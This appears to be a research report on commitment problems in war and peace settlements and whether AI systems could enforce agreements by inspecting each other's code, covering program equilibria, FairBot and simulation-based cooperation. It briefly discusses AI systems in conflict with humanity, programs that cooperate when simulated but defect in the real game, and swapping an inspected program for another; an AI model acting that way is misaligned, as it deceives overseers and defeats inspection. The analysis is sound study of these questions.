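# Inspecting AI internals in place of an outside guarantor of agreements

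## Why agreements need a guarantor

A commitment problem arises when two parties would both benefit from a deal, but one of them will later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself now. Political scientists use the idea to explain why wars break out between sides that understand each other well, and why peace talks collapse after the parties have settled nearly everything. The usual remedy is a guarantor, an outside party that can detect, punish or prevent a breach. Courts and police fill this role for ordinary contracts, but agreements between governments, or between a government and a rebel army, often have no guarantor.

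Advanced AI systems may end up in the same position, towards each other and towards people. Unlike governments, they consist of program code and stored numbers, which another party could in principle read. AI systems might therefore keep agreements that no outsider enforces by examining each other's internals and making their own conduct depend on what they find. Whether this could work depends on what a guarantor does, and most of the evidence on that comes from human wars.

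### A deal both sides want and cannot keep

Suppose A and B have a pie worth 1 to divide this year and another worth 1 to divide next year. Either side can go to war instead. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.2, and the winner takes everything from then on. A would win a war today with probability 0.8, but by next year B will have grown so much stronger that A's chance will be only 0.2. Both sides know this. Next year B will propose the division, and A can accept it or fight.

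If A fought next year, it would have a one-in-five chance of winning a pie worth 1 and would lose 0.2 by fighting, so its expected gain would be zero. B will therefore offer A nothing next year, and A will have no better option than to accept. This means the most A can get from peace is all of this year's pie, worth 1. If A fights this year, it has a 0.8 chance of winning both pies and again loses 0.2 by fighting, for an expected gain of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.4. So A attacks, and B's expected gain is 0.2 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.2.

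The war wastes 0.4 out of a total of 2. A division that gave A 1.5 and B 0.5 would leave both better off than fighting.

| Outcome | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Peace without a guarantor, at its best for A | 1 | 1 |
| The agreed division, if B keeps to it | 1.5 | 0.5 |

To reach 1.5, A must receive all of this year's pie and half of next year's. But next year B can keep that half, and A will no longer be able to punish B for it. A foresees this and fights today, even if B's promise is sincere. Being free to break its word lowers B's payoff by 0.3 (from 0.5 to 0.2) and A's by only 0.1, so B would willingly give up something to have somebody enforce its promise.

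The argument that agreements need a guarantor goes back to *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995). War destroys lives and resources, so Fearon reasoned that some peaceful division must exist that both sides would prefer, and he asked why rational leaders fail to reach it. He found two answers. Leaders may have private information about their own strength or resolve and reasons to misrepresent it. Or they may know everything about each other and still be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. He illustrated the second problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated meetings don't help, because whoever trusts wrongly is killed and cannot retaliate.

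Fearon insists that this mistrust does not come from ignorance. In his model of preventive war, where a declining state attacks before a rising one overtakes it, both sides understand each other's motives perfectly well. The declining state need not even fear a later attack. It fears the peace that it will have to accept. Before 1914, he suggests, Russia might have wished to promise Austria restraint in the Balkans, but such a deal was "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". (He does not think that this logic produced the First World War by itself, only that it made Berlin more willing to run the risk.)

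If A tries to solve this problem by looking inside B, A needs to find something that will still hold B to the agreement next year, when B's interests favor breaking it. Finding that B honestly wishes for peace now would not make A any safer.

More knowledge can even make war more likely. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of Britain in 1939, which became steadily surer of what Hitler wanted and therefore surer that it would not accommodate him. Powell's main result is that Fearon's various commitment problems share a single mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. Bargaining breaks down if the amount the growing side could secure by fighting rises between now and later by more than the surplus, which is what remains of the pie once each side has received what it could get by fighting now.

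In the example, B could get 0.2 by fighting this year and 0.6 by fighting next year, a rise of 0.4. The surplus is 2 − 1.4 − 0.2, also 0.4, so the example is exactly at Powell's threshold, and war follows because B proposes next year's division. If A proposed it instead, A could offer B the 0.6 it would get by fighting and keep 0.4. Peace would then be worth 1.4 to A, the same as war. If A's later chance of winning were 0.1, war would follow no matter who made the offer.

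If A's chance fell only to 0.7, fighting next year would be worth 0.5 to A. B would have to offer that much, so the division into 1.5 and 0.5 would hold without a guarantor. The terms are the same in both cases, which differ only in whether A can still hurt B when B must hand over A's share.

Sometimes the agreement itself shifts the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon says one main reason was that the Finns feared he would use the gain to press for more. Disarmament is the extreme case, because a side that gives up its weapons also gives up its means of enforcing the treaty.

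### How civil wars end

In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, Walter (1997) applied this idea to past wars. Between 1940 and 1990, 55 percent of wars between states ended through negotiation, but only 20 percent of civil wars did. Her explanation is that states can sign a peace, withdraw behind their borders and keep their armies, while a government and its rebels have to merge into one country with one army. Each must therefore sooner or later disband the force that protects it, when no neutral police exist.

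She does not think the parties can solve this problem by designing a better agreement. Even if they disarm slowly and in matching steps, at some point a side will no longer be able to defend itself, and its opponent need only wait for that point. A plan that is 95 percent safe may still be unacceptable to people who expect to die in the other 5 percent. And the new joint institutions that should protect everyone will at first employ officials from the two warring camps.

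To test this, she collected the 41 civil wars that ended in the period and met a standard definition, which required, among other things, at least a thousand battle deaths a year. For each war she recorded whether the two sides negotiated seriously, whether a settlement followed and held for at least five years, and whether an outside power promised to protect the parties while they carried out the settlement. She counted a public promise without troops as a weak guarantee, at least 500 soldiers as a moderate one, and 10,000 or more as a strong one.

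Serious negotiations took place in 17 of the 41 wars, and in 94 percent of those the parties drafted a cease-fire, so talks seldom failed because the parties had nothing to offer each other. An outside power gave a guarantee in six of the 17, and all six ended in a lasting settlement. Two of the other eleven also did, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970. Walter argues that these two support her case, because the opponents there had no organised partisan armies to disband and so never went through a period when they could not defend themselves. Long, deadly or stalemated wars were somewhat more likely to end in settlement. Mediators, ethnic divisions and the ease of splitting up the country had no statistically significant effect.

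Zimbabwe is her most vivid case. The guerrillas of the Patriotic Front signed the Lancaster House Agreement of 1979 only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops and keep them there until a new government was in place. Some of these troops were stationed in the assembly areas where the guerrillas gathered. The guerrilla leader Robert Mugabe later called their presence "the really vital element", because it kept the Rhodesian forces from attacking those camps. In a 1977 interview, he had said he would rather let the white leader Ian Smith have every seat in parliament while the guerrillas controlled the army than win a parliamentary majority and leave the army to Smith.

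All six guaranteed settlements held, but six is a small sample. Walter also admits in a footnote that massive foreign forces counted as a guarantee if they brought peace to a country at war, which builds success into the definition for the two strong guarantees, both in Lebanon. Some of the six settlements might have held anyway, since Dwyer (2017), in *Window for Peace*, found that outside powers are more likely to give guarantees when they believe the parties already prefer a settlement to more fighting. Separatist wars also fit Walter's theory poorly. Rebels who break away can keep their army, so on her theory these wars should be easier to settle, yet only one of seven ended in a settlement. She suggests that governments refuse to give up territory for reasons of reputation, which may be right but is an addition to the theory.

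Peceny and Stanley (2001) make the sharpest criticism in *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America*, where they deny that outsiders must always offer forceful guarantees. They argue that foreign support for liberal democracy, without coercion, can end a civil war by changing the combatants' institutions and even their identities. Walter's data cannot settle the matter, because her five-year rule excluded El Salvador. Her sample includes Nicaragua as a moderate guarantee because of 800 armed Venezuelan paratroopers and 260 unarmed United Nations peacekeepers. That is a small force for a country at war, and the treaty also let the Contra rebels police their own zones, which covered about a fifth of the country.

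The objection seems to count against the need for force but not the need for outsiders, since Peceny and Stanley's own remedy is an international intervention. It also depends on the parties' aims changing. In the example, A and B have fixed aims, and how far an AI system's aims could change is an open question.

Later statistical work supports a weaker form of Walter's claim. *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (2020), a review article that Walter co-wrote, reports that many quantitative studies find a strong link between peacekeepers and peace, "notwithstanding a number of well-known problems", and that the more pressing questions are now how, when and why peacekeeping works. In *Q&A*, a 2011 interview with Legatis, the political scientist Page Fortna said that peacekeeping halves the risk that a country returns to war, partly because peacekeepers make a return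 to war less attractive and partly because they calm each side's suspicions about the other's intentions. That is a large effect, but far from a guarantee in the dictionary sense. Fortna was also talking about whether peace lasts, while Walter asked whether talks produce a settlement at all. The evidence on Walter's question is more disputed. *Peacekeeping*, an article in the Yale Journal of International Affairs, dismisses the hope that peacekeepers help enemies reach a settlement as closer to wishful thinking than to reality.

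### The four jobs of a guarantor

Dwyer distinguishes three kinds of guarantee: those that verify what the parties do, those that give operational support with tasks such as demobilising fighters, and those that enforce the terms. For this report, a slightly different division of the guarantor's work is more useful: detecting a breach, judging it, punishing it, and protecting the side that disarms first.

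Detecting means finding out what the parties have done, such as whether the soldiers came to the camps and whether they handed in all their weapons. This is the least demanding job, and the United Nations has often promised to do only this. In Angola in 1991 and Mozambique in 1992, it agreed to monitor and verify demobilisation under comprehensive peace agreements. Mozambique then had peace for about twenty years. In Angola, as Dwyer recounts, the parties never implemented the treaty and the war resumed. Two cases prove little, but the observers had much the same task in both, so their presence was plainly not enough to decide the outcome.

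The guarantor's role as judge is easier to overlook. Walter notes that frightened parties become hypersensitive to the smallest violation, and Mugabe recalled "nasty incidents here and there" during the Zimbabwean transition. Somebody has to decide whether each incident was a breach, a local feud or an accident, and both sides have to accept the answer. Otherwise, any incident can serve as a reason, or a pretext, for going back to war.

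Punishing means making the violator lose more from a breach than it gains. In the example B gains 0.5 by keeping next year's half pie, so a guarantor who would certainly fine B more than 0.5 makes the promise credible. If the guarantor catches only half of all breaches, the fine has to be more than 1. Detection and punishment can therefore substitute for each other to some extent, but no fine is large enough if the chance of detection is zero. The threat must also be believable. According to Walter, a guarantor needs an interest of its own in upholding the promise, enough military strength to punish whichever side violates the treaty, and some visible sign of resolve, such as troops already in place. In Laos and Vietnam the foreign forces left after the agreements, and fighting resumed soon afterwards.

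Protecting is a separate job from punishing because punishment may come too late. A gunslinger who has been shot in the back doesn't benefit when his killer is hanged. The Commonwealth troops were in the assembly areas so that the guerrillas would survive the months in which they could not defend themselves. In the pie example, a protector stops A's later chances from falling to 0.2. It need not restore them in full, since the bargain already enforces itself at 0.7. Walter's cases similarly show that a party needs less outside protection when it keeps more of its own strength. The 1972 peace in Sudan had the weakest guarantee in her study, hardly more than a personal promise by the Ethiopian emperor Haile Selassie, but it also split the army's southern command equally between northerners and southerners. The vaguer treaties in Lebanon needed thousands of foreign soldiers.

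### Parties with no sheriff

Many AI systems will have courts to guarantee their agreements. If one company's purchasing agent cheats another's, the injured company can sue. Agreements are harder to guarantee when no court can compel the parties to keep them.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to AI systems with broadly human abilities and goals that conflict with ours. He expects commitment problems to be especially likely between these systems and humanity, in part because AI capabilities may grow in sudden jumps. Every human state might be a party to such a conflict, or at least not neutral in it, which would leave no outsider to guarantee a settlement. AI systems would also start with no government among themselves. Goldstein imagines that they might build one, starting with joint funds and mutual protection schemes and later adding police forces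 and taxes. That government could be a guarantor, but someone would have to create it first, and until it had a record it would have the weakness that Walter saw in new institutions after a civil war. States that compete to build advanced AI are in Fearon's original situation, with no power above them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before one of these states succeeds.

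Unlike human enemies, AI systems have internals that somebody could inspect. For a conventional program, the relevant part is the source code, the instructions that the computer follows. A programmer who reads "if the other side disarmed, disarm" in the code knows something about what the program will do.

Reading the code reveals much less about the neural networks behind current AI systems. The code is fairly short and mostly describes how to multiply and add long lists of numbers. What the system has learned is in its weights, which are numbers set during training. Together with the network's architecture, the weights determine what it computes. The activations are the numbers that arise inside the network while it processes a particular input. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 that receives the inputs 3 and 4 computes 2 × 3 − 1 × 4, so its activation is 2. Different inputs can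 change the activation but not the weights. A large network contains billions of weights, and none of them is a readable instruction such as "disarm". As Goldstein points out, such a system picks up its goals indirectly in training rather than simply being given them by its developers.

Inspection means examining another party's internals (its code, weights or activations) rather than only watching its conduct. The observers in Angola and Mozambique, who watched conduct, could count rifles but could not examine a general's mind to learn what he would do after they left. In the example, watching conduct does not help A, because A will see at once that B has kept the second pie but will learn this too late to use it. Inspection might let A learn today what B will do next year. If B could show A a rule that already binds B to share as long as A does not attack, A would have a reason to wait.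 No peacekeeper has offered that much, but it may not be all that peacekeepers provide. It is still an open question which of their tasks inspection could take over, among detecting a breach, judging it, punishing it and protecting the side that disarms first.

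## The case for inspection: programs that read each other

Fearon's two gunslingers are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect, and each player's payoff depends on both choices. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A earns 1 more by defecting (3 instead of 2 if B cooperates, 0 instead of −1 if B defects), and the same holds for B. So both defect and get 0, though each would get 2 if both cooperated. Promising to cooperate doesn't help, because promises don't change the payoffs. A guarantor who fined every defector 2 would solve the problem, but A and B don't have one.

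In an open-source game, or program game, each player writes a computer program to play in their place, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) credits McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988) with first showing that this allows cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) trace the concept to Howard alone. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave the field its name and its standard form. He had in mind software that acts for its users on the internet, for instance by deciding whether to share a user's disk space. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file, which other programs can read.

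### A program that looks for its own copy

Consider the following program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect."

Suppose B submits this program. If A submits it too, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and A gets 2. If A submits anything else, B's program defects, and A gets at most 0. So A cannot gain by switching, and by the same reasoning neither can B. Tennenholtz calls such a set of programs a program equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

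This one line of code does all four jobs of a guarantor. It detects a breach by comparing two texts before anyone acts, while the observers in Angola could only report what had already happened. It leaves nothing to judge, because the texts are either identical or not. It punishes a deviation by defecting, so the deviator loses the 2 it would otherwise have earned. And it protects its owner, who never gets −1, because the program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself.

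These programs can also enforce uneven deals. Say A and B agree that B will always cooperate while A defects half the time, so A averages 2.5 and B averages 0.5. Both can submit the same program, which carries out the deal if the two texts match and defects otherwise. Even if B dislikes the terms, any other program would earn it at most 0. A can't cheat by defecting slightly more often than agreed, because B's program can read the probability in A's text, whereas an observer who only watched A's conduct would have trouble telling 50 percent from 55.

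Tennenholtz proved a general version of this. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to, which is 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the players can produce an outcome by each choosing a move, possibly at random, and that outcome gives every player at least its threat point, then some program equilibrium produces it. Economists call results like this folk theorems. The older ones are about players who meet repeatedly and can punish each other next time, but Tennenholtz's players meet only once.

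The program's weakness is that it cooperates only with a program whose text is identical to its own. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two copies will defect against each other if one has a single added comment, which the computer ignores when it runs the program, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, imagine two communities that come up with the same idea but write it down slightly differently, so their programs would defect against each other forever.

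Ideally, the program would compare the two programs' behavior instead of their code. Computer scientists have proved that no method can do this for every pair of programs, but a program only needs to establish that its current opponent will cooperate.

### Cooperating on proof

One way to establish this is by mathematical proof. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) presents a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. A proof here is a string of symbols that follows from fixed axioms by fixed rules, so a computer can check it. Programmers already use tools such as Coq and HOL to prove things about software.

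FairBot's choice is easy to work out against some opponents. If the opponent cooperates with everybody, there is a short proof that it will cooperate, so FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. If the opponent always defects, no such proof exists, and FairBot defects.

When FairBot meets another FairBot, both cooperate. Almost everyone expects both to defect, because each cooperates only after finding a proof that the other cooperates. Neither contains an instruction to go first, so it seems that both searches must fail. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen consider the problem, including himself, got it wrong at first. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put it to about 100 computer science students and faculty over several talks, and around 95 percent expected the search to fail.

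The two programs cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem says that a system of axioms that can prove the statement "if C is provable, then C is true" can also prove C itself.

Let C be the statement that the two FairBots cooperate. If a proof of C exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes C true. The proof system can prove this implication because it follows from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove C itself, so both programs find a proof and cooperate.

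This can look like a conjuring trick, so it is worth seeing how the proof works. It starts from a sentence that refers to itself:

*S: If S is provable, then the two programs cooperate.*

Logicians have a standard method for building such sentences. Critch and colleagues summarise the rest in words, roughly as follows.

1. Suppose S has a proof. A computer can check that proof, so the system can also prove that S is provable. Combining this with S gives a proof that the programs cooperate.
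2. If there is a proof that the programs cooperate, they will find it and cooperate, because their code makes them do so.
3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if S is provable, the programs cooperate. But this is exactly what S states, so we have just proved S.
4. Since S is provable, the programs cooperate.

Only step 2 depends on what the programs are like. A program that always defects would fail at this step, because finding a proof wouldn't change what it does.

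Löb's theorem doesn't let mathematicians prove whatever they like. Critch gives the example of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. A system that could prove the seemingly harmless claim "if the hypothesis is provable, then it is true" could also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false. A sound system can therefore prove this kind of claim, which is the premise of Löb's theorem, only for statements that it can prove anyway. Mutual cooperation between FairBots is one of those statements because of how FairBot is coded.

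#### Searches that must stop

The search described so far could go on forever, but real programs have limited time and memory. Barasz and co-authors worked with idealised programs that have no such limits, and in the 2021 revision of their paper they note that bounded versions of its results remained unproved. But Critch had found a bounded version for the simplest programs, including FairBot.

Critch's FairBot checks only proofs of up to k characters. His bounded form of Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots always cooperate once k is above some threshold. The proof that they cooperate fits within the limit because its length grows very slowly with k. Raising k from a thousand to a billion adds only six digits to the number, but makes the space for the proof a million times larger.

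Below the threshold, the programs may fail to prove even obvious things. For example, ten characters are too few to prove that a program that always defects will defect. Critch and colleagues are confident that a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be enough.

Critch also shows that the two programs can have different code and different search limits. Each must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and its search limit must be higher when its opponent's code is longer. Any two such programs cooperate if their limits are large enough, so adding a comment to one program's code no longer prevents cooperation.

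FairBot also can't be exploited. It cooperates only if it has found a proof that its opponent cooperates, and in a sound system whatever is provable is true. Its owner therefore never gets −1, even against an opponent whose author is much cleverer than FairBot's and wants to deceive it. For the same reason, no opponent can earn 3 against FairBot, so the best anyone can do is to cooperate and earn 2.

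To earn that 2, however, an opponent has to cooperate in a way that FairBot can verify. A program that would have cooperated gets nothing if its code is too tangled to analyse within the limit. Critch and colleagues count this as an advantage, because it gives programmers a reason to write code that others can understand.

Speed is a more practical worry, because trying every string in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search doesn't affect the theorem. If both programs try the known proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. The researchers conjecture that FairBot could run on an ordinary computer, but leave building it as an open problem.

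A fast search won't help if no short proof exists, which seems likely for neural networks. Cooper and colleagues warn that when the opponent is a large neural network, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output, so the proof-based approach works worst on the kind of system that AI companies build.

### Cooperating by simulation

Running a program is often easier than proving things about it, so a program could simulate its opponent and copy whatever it does. But two programs that did this would simulate each other forever. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposes that the program cooperate with some small probability e without running the simulation. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

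Suppose e is 0.1 and two of these programs play each other. One time in ten, A's program cooperates immediately. The other nine times, it runs B's program, which either cooperates immediately or runs A's program again, and so on. Each run has a one in ten chance of being the last, so the chain averages ten runs, and only about one chain in 200 goes past 50. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies the result of the program it ran, so the two programs always cooperate and each player gets 2.

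Suppose B submits a program that always defects. One time in ten, A's program cooperates without simulating B's program, which gives B 3. The other nine times, it runs the simulation, in which B defects, and so it defects too, which gives B 0. B averages 0.3, when it could have had 2 by cooperating.

B also does worse if it defects only some of the time. Each extra percentage point of defection gains B 0.01 from its own move but loses it 0.027 because A's program cooperates less often. If B defects half the time, it averages 1.15.

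The deterrent works for any e up to two-thirds, since a constant defector earns 3e and a cooperator earns 2. Oesterheld finds the same limit for slightly different payoffs. A's program loses 1 whenever it cooperates blindly with a defector, so with e at 0.1 it averages −0.1 against a constant defector. Lowering e to 0.01 cuts the average loss to 0.01 but lengthens the average chain to 100 runs.

The next table shows what the owner of each program earns against four opponents, if FairBot has a large enough limit and e is 0.1.

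| Opponent | Copy-checker | FairBot | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A copy with one added comment | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A constant defector | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| A constant cooperator | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Oesterheld compares the simulator to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Fearon's gunslingers have no safe first round in which to try this. The simulator plays the earlier rounds in simulation, where nobody gets hurt, before making its one real move.

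All of this assumes that the opponent's program can't tell whether it is being simulated. A program that could tell would be able to cooperate in the simulation and defect in the actual game. In the program game it can't tell, because the simulated program receives exactly the same input as the real one.

Oesterheld shows that players don't have to agree in advance on which approach to use. If FairBot cooperates, the simulator certainly will too, either blindly or by copying FairBot. So a proof that the simulator cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, which would make the simulator cooperate, and by Löb's theorem the proof exists. The copy-checker is the exception, since it defects against both.

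In the bottom row of the table, FairBot and the simulator get only 2 from an opponent that would have let them take 3. The AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) discusses how to avoid this. One answer is PrudentBot, from Barasz et al., which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects.

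Critch and colleagues suggest that PrudentBots, by exploiting unconditional cooperators, could drive them out of a population, which would make it harder for constant defectors to survive. They leave open whether a version of PrudentBot with bounded proofs exists.

#### More than two players

Oesterheld's original program can fail to finish when it has to simulate two opponents instead of one. With e at 0.1, each run starts 1.8 new runs on average, so the simulations multiply. By Cooper and colleagues' formula, the process finishes only about one time in nine.

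Their solution gives all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to determine how many imaginary rounds came before, then simulates all the programs in those rounds by passing them shortened versions of the sequence. Every simulation is closer to the end than the one that started it, so the process always stops. The programs can also respond to the whole imagined history, whereas Oesterheld's original could respond only to the last move. With small e, these simulations repeat each other so often that the expected running time is infinite, but storing and reusing the results makes it manageable.

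With shared random numbers, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem almost as broad as Tennenholtz's. Their programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives every player strictly more than its threat point, including outcomes in which the players coordinate their random choices. Without shared random numbers, the programs can't sustain all of these outcomes. In the counterexample, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects against two cooperators takes 14 and leaves them nothing. If any two hire a lawyer, the lawyer enforces an equal split that leaves each pirate with 9.

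Two pirates must act together to punish a defector with the lawyer. But without shared random numbers, the two honest pirates run separate simulations, and often only one catches the defector. The first pirate can defect three-quarters of the time and average more than 10.6, whether the others respond by hiring lawyers or defecting. Cooper and colleagues show that, given a mild condition about halting, no programs that rely on simulation can sustain full cooperation here, although programs that compared texts could.

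This limit doesn't affect the Prisoner's Dilemma in the table above, where each player's payoff is the sum of one amount set by its own move and another set by the other player's move. For games like this, with any number of players, Cooper and colleagues prove their folk theorem without shared random numbers. In other games, the parties may still need someone to provide random numbers that they all trust, though that is a far smaller demand than an army of peacekeepers.

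### Too many possible deals

Programs are one way to make a conditional commitment, a binding rule of the form "I cooperate if your rule makes you cooperate with me". *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives two everyday examples. When shops promise to match any competitor's price, none of them gains by undercutting the others, and they can all charge what a monopolist would. And in a contract, each side commits to honour the terms on condition that the other side does too. (Of course, both examples normally have a court behind them.)

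Kalai and colleagues (2010) prove that, in any two-player game, conditional commitments can make any achievable outcome an equilibrium if it gives each player at least its threat point. This result is known as the commitment folk theorem. Participation is voluntary, since each player can still play the original game without committing to anything. Critch and colleagues point out that Tennenholtz's programs may act at random, whereas Kalai's are deterministic and their designers may choose between them at random.

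This theorem is very encouraging for anyone who hopes to do without a guarantor. If the players can bind themselves conditionally, they can reach any reasonable deal.

But the theorem doesn't determine which deal they will reach. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the even split of 2 and 2 and the uneven split of 2.5 and 0.5 are both equilibria. So is 0 and 0, because if both players submit programs that always defect, neither gains by switching. Suppose A submits a copy-checker for the uneven deal that favours A, and B submits one for the reverse. The texts don't match, so both programs defect. Both players get nothing because they hadn't agreed on a deal, even though each was able to commit to one.

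### Surprising outcomes

Critch and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that a program's behavior can be hard to predict even when all its code is public. They call FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and compare it with its mirror image, CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". CUPOD cooperates by default and defects only after proving that its opponent will defect, so it never exploits anyone. One would expect two CUPODs to cooperate more readily than two FairBots.

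If their limits are large enough, two CUPODs defect against each other, by the same reasoning as before. If there were a proof that both defect, both would find it and defect, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. The suspicious programs end up with 2 each and the trusting ones with 0. If the CUPODs' limits were too small to find the proof, they would cooperate. So making them better able to understand each other ends their cooperation, much as better knowledge of Hitler made Britain more willing to fight in 1939.

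Critch and colleagues apply this to human institutions. Two organisations may be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal. If they open their books while still cooperating on that basis, their reasoning about each other may lead them into conflict. Critch and colleagues advise them to adopt FairBot's policy before opening their books.

They also sketch how two organisations with FairBot's policy could reach cooperation in practice. Each inspects the other's rules, culture and staff, and then both sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate. If the statement works, it does so because each side's internal policy is to cooperate once it knows that the other will. The statement isn't a contract and adds no means of enforcement.

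Other results are just as hard to guess. One program cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's. Two of these programs cooperate with each other, even though it looks as if they should get stuck waiting, and each also cooperates with FairBot. Another program defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. Two of these defect against each other, even though the rule sounds like ordinary self-defence. Critch and colleagues conjecture that when FairBot meets CUPOD, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, but nobody has proved it.

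This is a problem for the folk theorems, since an equilibrium is only useful to designers who can work out what their programs will do. Critch and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to model designers as in equilibrium if they can't foresee the outcome of a single game. But the problem may be smaller than it sounds, because designers can choose their programs, and FairBot's most important property, that nobody can exploit it, holds against every opponent, including unpredictable ones.

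The results also don't seem to depend on the programs being perfectly predictable. Critch and colleagues consider a version of FairBot that cooperates with probability q once it has proved that its opponent will cooperate with at least that probability. When q is 0.95, two such programs both cooperate at least 90 percent of the time. More speculatively, they suggest that systems need not reason by formal proof. The argument requires only that a system can derive beliefs from other beliefs, represent those derivations, and keep track of how much computation they take. A highly general reasoner could probably do this. If so, similar results might hold for AI systems that learn from data, but no theorem shows that they do.

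### Is enforcement easy for AIs?

In online debates about AI, some people conclude from work like this that AIs will find it easy to enforce agreements once they have solved bargaining. They divide any conflict into these two problems. Bargaining means choosing one of the deals that neither side could improve on without hurting the other, and enforcement means making sure that nobody cheats. They think bargaining is hard, partly because nobody has defined precisely how it differs from extortion. But they think most methods of enforcement lead to the same set of outcomes, whether the AIs inspect each other's source code or jointly build a new AI and hand everything over to it.

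The mathematics supports this view. Tennenholtz compares texts, Cooper and colleagues use simulations, and Kalai and colleagues use abstract commitments, yet all arrive at nearly the same set of possible deals. The division into two problems also fits the folk theorems, which settle whether the parties can keep a deal but not which deal they choose. Critch and colleagues add that the standard idea of equilibrium already assumes that players somehow come to know each other's strategies. If players can become that transparent to each other, they could often do better by using the transparency to reveal binding commitments.

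However, the claim that enforcement is easy rests on three assumptions, all of which the program game simply builds in.

- **Exact code.** Each program receives the true and complete text of the other. In real life, A would probably get the text from B, who has an obvious reason to send a more cooperative version. For a neural network, the text would also have to include the weights. Theorists published results in 2026 on players who can read each other only in part, and earlier work covers games in which only one side can simulate the other. But the theorems described here are about players who see everything.
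- **Guaranteed execution.** The program that A reads is the one that runs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs act as soon as they have read each other, so nobody has time to replace them. In the example of the two pies, B would have a whole year to swap the sharing program that it showed A for one that keeps everything. Something has to stop B from doing so. In Tennenholtz's model, the players give their programs to a computer that runs them as written.
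- **Actions fixed by the program.** Whatever the program outputs is what its owner does. Tennenholtz notes that the computer that runs the programs need not have the authority to carry out the actions they choose. Like most game theorists, he assumes that the actions follow. This is reasonable for a program that bids in an online auction, where the output is the bid. If the output is "disarm", somebody still has to destroy the weapons, and B may own a second system that nobody has inspected.

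## The case for keeping a guarantor

Sceptics doubt that advanced AI systems could meet the program game's assumptions in the agreements that matter most. The systems may be unable to understand each other's internals, and a system that knows exactly what its counterpart will do may still be unable to stop it.

### As opaque as brains

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys how AI systems could bind themselves in a world where none of them dominates and no outside law controls them all. She defines commitment ability as an agent's ability to give others the same picture of its future conduct that it has itself. An agent that sincerely intends to share next year but can't convince anybody has little commitment ability.

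She looks for three properties in a method of commitment. It should work for a wide range of contracts, whereas many human commitments hold only because of some lucky circumstance. Lending an expensive camera to a sibling is less risky than lending it to a stranger, for example, but rival states can't create that kind of family tie. The method should also work for any AI architecture, or at least for those that developers are likely to build. And the parties must be able to afford it. She finds no method that clearly has all three properties.

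Programs that read each other can express almost any deal, but advanced AI systems may not be built in a way that lets them do this. According to Leskelä, early writers on AI safety often pictured such systems as elegant designs built on general principles of intelligence. Two systems of this kind might easily read each other, and if each had its goals written down in a compact formula, they could even merge the formulas into one. But developers have made progress mostly by training ever larger systems in ever more complex environments, and much less by working out how intelligence works. If this continues, the resulting systems may be as messy as human brains and understand each other no better than people do. They might do worse, because two AI systems trained by different methods would lack the shared evolutionary history that adapted humans to cooperate with one another.

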